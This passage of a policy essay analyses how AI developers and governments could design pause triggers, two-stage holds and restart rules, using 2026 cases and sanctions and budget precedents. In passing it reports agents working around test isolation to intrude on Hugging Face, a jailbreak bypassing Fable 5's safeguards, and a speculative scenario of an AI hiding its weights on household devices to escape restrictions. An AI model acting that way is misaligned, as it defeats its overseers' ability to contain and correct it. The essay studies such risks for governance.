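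Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everybody. The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic later established that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it too. On this account, the order responded to a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it also reports that government testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

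Nobody had said what would end the suspension. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials, and that the two sides were working on a policy for future cases. The controls ended on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the interruption lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

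Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw in it "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Anthropic wants a statutory process but doesn't object to the power itself. It argued that the standard behind the order would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

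Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for such bypasses, or jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability, and Fable 5 would probably have kept running under a rule based on the scale. A fixed rule can therefore prevent an unnecessary response as well as compel a necessary one. The result would depend heavily on who did the scoring, since the company and the government looked at the same report in this case and disagreed.

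### Do companies move their thresholds as they get close?

The most serious charge against voluntary tripwires is that companies rewrite them before they have to act. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Less than nine months later, Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, this finding could have forced a pause if the matching safeguards were not ready.

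OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier. Under the first version, from December 2023, it could release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop one further only if the risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision, which also introduced the clause about careless rivals, allowed OpenAI to release high-risk models with suitable protections, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model at the Critical level. The 2023 wording would have made Astra's release harder to justify, although OpenAI could have argued that its safeguards lowered the score.

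The 2025 revision also ended pre-release testing for persuasion and manipulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the revision no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments. Other specialists praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

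One remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment, which would hold a company to the rules that a cautious person would have written in 2020. Supporters add that a company should pause when its model looks potentially dangerous, even if it can dispute whether the model quite meets the description in those rules. But critics and companies today will imagine different rules, and each side will conclude that a cautious person in 2020 would have agreed with it.

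There is also a good case for revising the written rules. OpenAI drafted its first framework well before models came near these capabilities, so its guesses about which dangers would come first were bound to be partly wrong. The framework concentrated on release, but the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased model in a test. A company that refused on principle to change its thresholds would still be focusing on the wrong stage. One researcher defended even the removal of persuasion testing, arguing that disinformation is hard to assess before a model is in use. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that change was a mistake because models keep getting more persuasive.

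Anthropic defends its February change by citing competition more than ignorance. Amodei has since argued that voluntary commitments are no longer sufficient for some risks, according to Business Standard, but Anthropic dropped its own promise before any law had replaced it. That leaves Amodei's statement that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely, and only Anthropic can tell when that condition is met.

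The direction of revisions gives outsiders some evidence. If early thresholds were honest guesses, later knowledge should show that some were too strict and others too lenient. Suppose that a company makes five revisions and that honest learning is equally likely to push each one either way. The chance that all five loosen the rules is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 3\%$$

The real record is mixed and too short for such a test, and early drafters may have been too cautious in general. OpenAI's new rules of August 2026 for monitoring and isolating its research models were much stricter than the old ones. But both companies loosened the clauses that could have stopped a release or a training run altogether. They have accepted stricter conditions on continuing their work more readily than firm requirements to stop it.

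### Sanctions that came back by themselves

The UN sanctions on Iran followed a rule that a party couldn't rewrite. They would return 30 days after a participant in the 2015 nuclear deal complained, unless the Security Council voted otherwise, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block their return.

The United States was the first to try to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020. It had left the nuclear deal two years earlier, and 13 of the other 14 Security Council members held that it no longer had the right to file the complaint that starts the 30-day countdown. When the 30 days ended, the United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost all other countries carried on as before.

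On August 28, 2025, France, Germany and Britain lodged a complaint of their own. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No agreement followed. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got only four. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time. Russia and China called this invalid, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes.

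The mechanism worked as an automatic response, because no further majority had to form and opponents found no way to stop it. But the three governments were slow to trigger it. They formally accused Iran of breaking the deal in January 2020, then waited more than five years and acted only when the mechanism was about to expire in October 2025. The split over whether it was validly triggered also limits its effect, since sanctions work only as far as states enforce them. A joint trigger between AI developers could divide its members in the same way. A pause might begin as written, while one party insists that the test was improper and keeps training.

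### Cuts that Congress ordered for itself

The United States has twice used automatic spending cuts, called sequestration, to push Congress into a budget agreement. A 1985 law set deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the law required automatic cuts to both defense and domestic programs. Neither party wanted these cuts, and the law's sponsors hoped the threat of them would make Congress negotiate.

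The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the provision that made them automatic. The law had given the job of determining the cuts to the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, and the Court held that such an official can't exercise executive power. In 1987 Congress amended the law to give the job to the White House budget office, and also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

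The trigger was also flawed because it depended on a deficit forecast, and an optimistic forecast could avert the cuts. The deficit target for fiscal 1990 was $100 billion, but the actual deficit was $221 billion. Congress replaced the targets with spending limits in autumn 1990.

The second attempt, in 2011, set cuts to begin in January 2013 if a committee of both parties failed to secure at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. The committee failed, but Congress delayed the cuts by two months and made them smaller. About $85 billion in cuts began on March 1. In April the aviation authority put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights, and within a week Congress had passed a bill to bring them back. A series of budget deals then raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021.

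Sequestration partly worked. The threat helped produce several budget deals, and for some years spending stayed below earlier plans. One part has outlasted the rest, a 2 percent cut in Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors. Congress suspended it during the pandemic but has extended it repeatedly, because each extension counts as savings that can pay for something else.

### Why some responses held and others didn't

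| Response | Trigger fixed in advance? | Response fixed in advance? | Who could call it off? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge | Yes | Yes | Anthropic | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Safeguards for Astra | Yes | In outline | OpenAI | In place before the formal finding |
| OpenAI's two pauses | No | No | OpenAI | Two weeks and 11 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | No | Anthropic | At least six weeks |
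| Fable 5 suspension | No | No | US government | 18 days |
| Iran sanctions, 2025 | Yes, on a complaint | Yes | Security Council, subject to veto | In effect, disputed by Russia and China |
| Budget cuts, 1985 law | Yes | Yes | Congress and the president | Partly struck down, then loosened |
| Budget cuts, 2011 law | Yes | Yes | Congress and the president | Two months late, then loosened |

Of the fully fixed responses, only the Iran sanctions took effect on schedule. They were also the only response that its opponents couldn't cancel without its supporters' consent. Congress could repeal its cuts by passing another law, and Anthropic could drop its pledge by publishing a new version of its policy.

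The 30-day pause between two developers would depend on the same point. Suppose each of them, independently, has a 70 percent chance of wanting to end the pause early. If either can leave alone, the pause lasts only if both want it to:

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$$

If they can end it early only by agreement, it lasts unless both want out:

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 51\%$$

The second figure assumes that a developer that wants to leave can't cheat instead. It also assumes that the pause is worth keeping, but a pause triggered by a false alarm would be just as hard to cancel.

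Whether a response is carried out seems to depend nearly as much on what it demands as on who can cancel it. Astra's safeguards took OpenAI time and computing power, but they led to a product it could sell. A pledge to stop for as long as necessary leads to no such product, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had made. The actual halts were short or partial, and mostly came after real intrusions into other organizations' systems, which were much harder to explain away than a test score. It also matters who bears the burden. The Commerce Department could keep Fable 5 offline for 18 days because the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, whereas the members of Congress who had voted for the budget cuts had to face delayed passengers.

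None of the 2026 responses required a competitor to do anything. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI began its second pause.

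## How can a trigger leave time to check and a way to stand down?

A pause that no developer can cancel alone is more likely to last, but a pause triggered by a false alarm then lasts as long as one triggered by a real danger. The drafters could give someone the power to cancel the pause, but this would expose it to the pressure that ended several earlier commitments. Or they could make the first response so small that a mistake does little harm, and require better evidence for a larger one.

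Existing laws and company policies offer little to copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Company policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta half marks for its promise to halt development of a model whose critical risks it can't reduce. Meta describes what it would do during a pause, including adding temporary safeguards and investigating whether practical barriers would prevent a catastrophe. But its policy lacks detail on how the work would stop and doesn't cover withdrawing a model after release.

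### Small steps and short holds

With a single fixed response, everyone knows what will happen after a failed test, and nobody can bargain over which level of response applies. But the same response has to suit both a doubtful alarm and a near-certain one. In the earlier example, only 27 percent of first alarms were real. That rate justifies a closer look more easily than a month's halt for every competitor. Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for each class of response should roughly match the damage the response would do. One failed test could then be enough to stop a training run, while cutting off a region's electricity would require overwhelming evidence. Each extra step adds a delay and another decision to fight over, so two steps are probably enough for a pact between developers.

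The first step can be automatic if it is short. One reason to automate it is that people often do nothing when they are free to act. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a subway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An engineer who sees a strange test result faces a harder judgment than those riders did, and may fear losing their job if the alarm proves false.

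A sudden stop can also do harm. In a chemical plant, it can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the equipment down in a set order. Stopping a training run is fairly harmless because the developer can restart from a saved copy, but switching off a model that hospitals rely on could harm patients. An automatic hold should therefore cover only training and internal research, and a person should decide whether to stop customers' services.

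### Who checks the alarm?

An outside certifier can examine one developer's model without showing it to the other developer, which helps with both trade secrets and antitrust law. Using a certifier also removes the suspicion that a developer has given its own model a failing result at a convenient moment. However, the certifier needs deep access and may depend on the company for work. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June proposal from Anthropic that would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator. Even an evaluator with no other ties to the company can lose the contract. A common fund could pay the evaluators instead, and the pact could assign them to models.

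*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving national AI safety institutes formal authority in a crisis. The institutes already have agreements with leading developers and experience of joint testing. In a pact between governments, though, each institute belongs to one of the parties. Two institutes from different countries could each run a test, so that neither government could stop the other's developers on its word alone.

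The rule also has to specify in advance whose judgment prevails. Perez sees this as the central question in the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic and the government disagreed about the same bypass. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei would let authorities block a model only under a clear procedure. For a two-day hold, that procedure could be as simple as a named certifier, a deadline and one person who hears appeals.

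### Undoing a response, or letting it lapse

Parties can reasonably act on weaker evidence if they can undo the response. A developer can resume a paused run, but it can't recover a deleted model that it never backed up, and a government can't undo an act of sabotage. The drafters can also limit which work stops. During its 14-day wait, Anthropic will let a new model do safety and security research once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News. An exemption like this lets researchers keep working on the problem, but someone has to enforce its limits.

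Systems can also restart in stages. Gruetzemacher recommends that they return in a "safe mode" for diagnosis before they resume normal operation. The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for some organizations before it lifted all its controls, but it had published no plan for doing so.

If a hold lapses unless someone renews it, the people who want it to continue have to produce evidence. This protects developers from a restriction that survives only because no official wants to take the blame for lifting it. But it also lets an opponent end the hold by delaying the vote. Suppose three certifiers vote independently on renewal, and each has a 90 percent chance of voting for it if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. Requiring all three votes would renew only 73 percent of necessary holds. A simple majority would renew 97 percent of them, and about 3 percent of unnecessary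 ones. The majority rule looks better, provided the developers have no vote.

### Telling others, and practicing

A private warning reaches the people who must act without alerting thieves or starting a panic. Public notice makes a hold harder to abandon quietly, and can reassure a foreign government that might otherwise guess at the reason. But markets can react strongly even to a passing remark. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading after Amodei's November essay mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

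The Chatham House paper recommends diplomatic back-channels during a crisis, and joint public statements about the cause once investigators have evidence. A pact could similarly require private notice within an hour and a public statement at the end of the first hold. A month-long halt might not stay secret anyway, since a listed company might have to tell its investors about it.

Rehearsals show whether these procedures would work even on a weekend. The parties should practice the restart as well as the stop, because they could disagree about either. An announced drill on a small run would cost little. An unannounced drill would test people better, but a foreign government might mistake it for a real emergency, so at least its officials should know the date in advance.

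### Accident or adversary?

How a hold should end depends on what triggered it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that give people time to investigate and then reset quickly. If an AI system resists its operators, he wants officials to keep each step in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

This is because containing a hostile system doesn't remove it. In his example, a system hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when restrictions end. This is speculative, and he acknowledges that the reassembled system might run very slowly. But a quick reset would let it try again, using what it learned from the first attempt.

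Gruetzemacher expects circuit breakers to meet little political resistance, since markets and power grids already have them, but he expects that preparing to escalate would require national-security-level authority. He generally opposes automatic shutdowns of critical infrastructure because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

The distinction is hard to apply in the first hours, and he concedes that his framework doesn't explain how to recognize it. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source. In September the AI evaluator Transluce reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. According to KTVU, Transluce found the tactics consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The Hugging Face attack also fits both categories, because OpenAI had failed to isolate a test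 properly and its agents then worked around the remaining barriers.

A sensible compromise is to start every hold automatically, like a circuit breaker, but set different conditions for restarting. The second developer's runs could resume on schedule, since nobody suspects its model, while the model that set off the alarm would stay isolated until someone had ruled out an adversary.

### When should a longer limit end?

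A limit that lasts for years should end for a better reason than reaching a set date. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when NATO's members and China should raise a hypothetical cap on training compute.

His survey covers arms treaties such as START and the Washington Naval Treaty, the conventions on nuclear and biological weapons, and agreements on climate and the ozone layer. None specifies an achievement that would end the treaty altogether. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. START, for example, allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized a country's supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members don't recognize that withdrawal.

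Finke wants a condition for relaxing the cap to have four properties. It should accurately track the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. It should preserve sovereignty, because a state with no way out may cheat. The parties should be able to verify it, and it should have worked in earlier agreements. He ranks the properties in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

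| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
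| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The high rating for verifying that no incidents have occurred seems generous, given how late companies found this year's intrusions. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A quiet period under the cap would be weak evidence about what would happen without it.

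Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope) rates highest for accuracy but is hard to define. One version would require a capable model that resists determined attackers. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

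He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society, and the members would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so the others could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

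Starting the cap before anyone can define safe conditions makes sense if the danger is near. But it puts off the hardest negotiation, and a member that wanted the cap to end might only have to reject every proposal until the deadline passed. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would reduce the problem if the most reluctant governments accepted that arrangement.

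### Drafts for a crisis that hasn't happened

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response.

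Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar argument for governments. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements close to impossible for now, but that a crisis might briefly change this. Governments would not have time to negotiate from scratch during a crisis, so they should draft agreements beforehand. The paper cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases, as a precedent. A full draft existed years before the politics allowed governments to adopt it.

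Such a draft should fix the main obligations and how they will be enforced, but be divided into parts so that governments can adopt the ones that suit the emergency. The Chatham House paper recommends domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. These would let officials demand data from companies, temporarily restrict operations and open international channels, with courts and transparency rules to limit abuse.

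Wilkinson and colleagues give Covid-19 as an example of a crisis that produced little lasting cooperation. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, politicized expert advice and blamed one another. This precedent is discouraging because an AI incident could easily begin with an argument about whose model it was. Wilkinson and colleagues expect better results when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally and happens in a field such as finance, where experts already have authority. They also concede that using a prepared draft would depend on political will at the time. Even so, a draft takes little work to write, and for the two developers it could include the antitrust permission that they would otherwise have to seek during an alarm.

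### A two-stage pact

The 30-day rule can become a two-stage pact. If a model fails the agreed test, both developers stop their largest runs for two days while a different laboratory tests the model. If the model fails again, a 30-day hold follows. Otherwise, the runs restart.

Take the same rates as before: 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and each test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Under a single-test rule with a 30-day hold, false alarms cost each developer an average of

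$$0.98 \times 0.05 \times 30 = 1.47 \text{ days}$$

for every model tested. If the tests are independent, the two-stage pact reduces this to

$$0.98 \times 0.05 \times 2 + 0.98 \times 0.05^2 \times 30 \approx 0.17 \text{ days}$$

If the industry tests 20 models a year, each developer loses about 3 days a year to false alarms instead of 29. But the pact misses 19 percent of dangerous models instead of 10 percent. For each extra dangerous model it misses, it avoids about 720 days of needless holds. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what such a model could do, and it would be a bad one if a single miss could kill millions of people.

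The table follows a real alarm and a false one, both starting on a Friday evening.

| Day | Real alarm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model fails. Both developers save and stop their largest runs, and the certifier privately tells the government. | The same |
| 1 | A second laboratory tests the model with its own tasks, while the first developer preserves the logs. | The same |
| 2 | The second test agrees. The 30-day hold begins, with a public statement of the reason and the end date. | The second test disagrees. Both developers restart, but the flagged model runs in safe mode. |
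| 3–24 | Researchers look for the fault and try repairs. | The certifier finds out why the first test failed and corrects it, then releases the model from safe mode. |
| 25 | Three certifiers vote on whether to renew the hold. | No further action |
| 32 | The hold ends unless they have renewed it. | No further action |

On day 2 nobody yet knows whether the alarm is real or false. A model that fails the first test and passes the second still has a 3.7 percent chance of being dangerous, nearly twice the 2 percent for an untested model, which is a good reason for the safe mode. In about one false alarm in 20, the model will also fail the second test, and both developers will lose the full 32 days.

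These gains depend on how independent the tests are. Suppose again that the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95 percent of its correct ones. The time lost to false alarms rises to about 0.83 days per model, or 17 days a year. The share of missed dangers falls to about 14 percent, because the second test overrules fewer correct alarms. If the second test always agrees with the first, the time lost is 1.57 days per model, more than under the single-test rule, because the parties wait two days for an answer they already have. The second laboratory should therefore use different staff and tasks, and if possible a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model did inside the company.

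### Would it hold up under pressure?

Anyone with the power to cancel a hold will face demands to use it. Developers are under commercial pressure even when they write their own rules. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait, instead of the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended, as a sign of such pressure.

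An override does the least damage early, when most alarms are false. Suppose an official would cancel 80 percent of needless holds but, under pressure, also 20 percent of necessary ones. Among 1,000 models, the first test produces 49 false alarms and 18 real ones. An override at that point would cancel about 39 needless holds and about 4 necessary ones. After two independent tests agree, only about 2 false alarms remain alongside 16 real ones, so the official would cancel about 2 needless holds and 3 necessary ones. The pact should therefore allow human discretion between the two tests and very little after the second, except through new evidence and a vote of the certifiers.

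The second laboratory may also need longer than two days, since a thorough evaluation can take weeks. The first hold should last until the test is finished, with a penalty for obstruction. Otherwise, a developer could escape the hold by delaying access to its model. Even then, by the same arithmetic, false alarms would cause less delay under the two-stage pact than under the single-test rule, as long as the check takes less than about 28 days.

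That works for a model whose training the developers can stop, but not for agents that have already spread into other companies' networks. Those agents would keep acting during the check, and halting training would not affect them. Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents, which two language models had classified, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Where an AI system acted physically or autonomously and a stop might have been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop it. He also finds that no AI-specific law in the United States gives officials the power to halt a system in operation. The pact would need a separate rule for escaped agents, under which the developer cuts their access immediately and investigates afterwards.

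Critics could also say that a short hold is too weak to matter. Two days won't make a dangerous model safe, and both developers could spend them preparing to restart. Thirty days may not be enough either. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the delay to its next model, which will last at least six weeks, helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. A larger fault, such as a model that has learned to deceive its testers, could take far longer to repair.

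But 30 days is a significant delay in this industry. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A joint hold keeps either developer from overtaking the other, though both lose ground to any company outside the pact. More seriously, the hold can end before the fault is fixed. The certifiers should therefore be able to renew it for the model that failed until a repaired version passes both tests, and let the second developer go back to work after 32 days.
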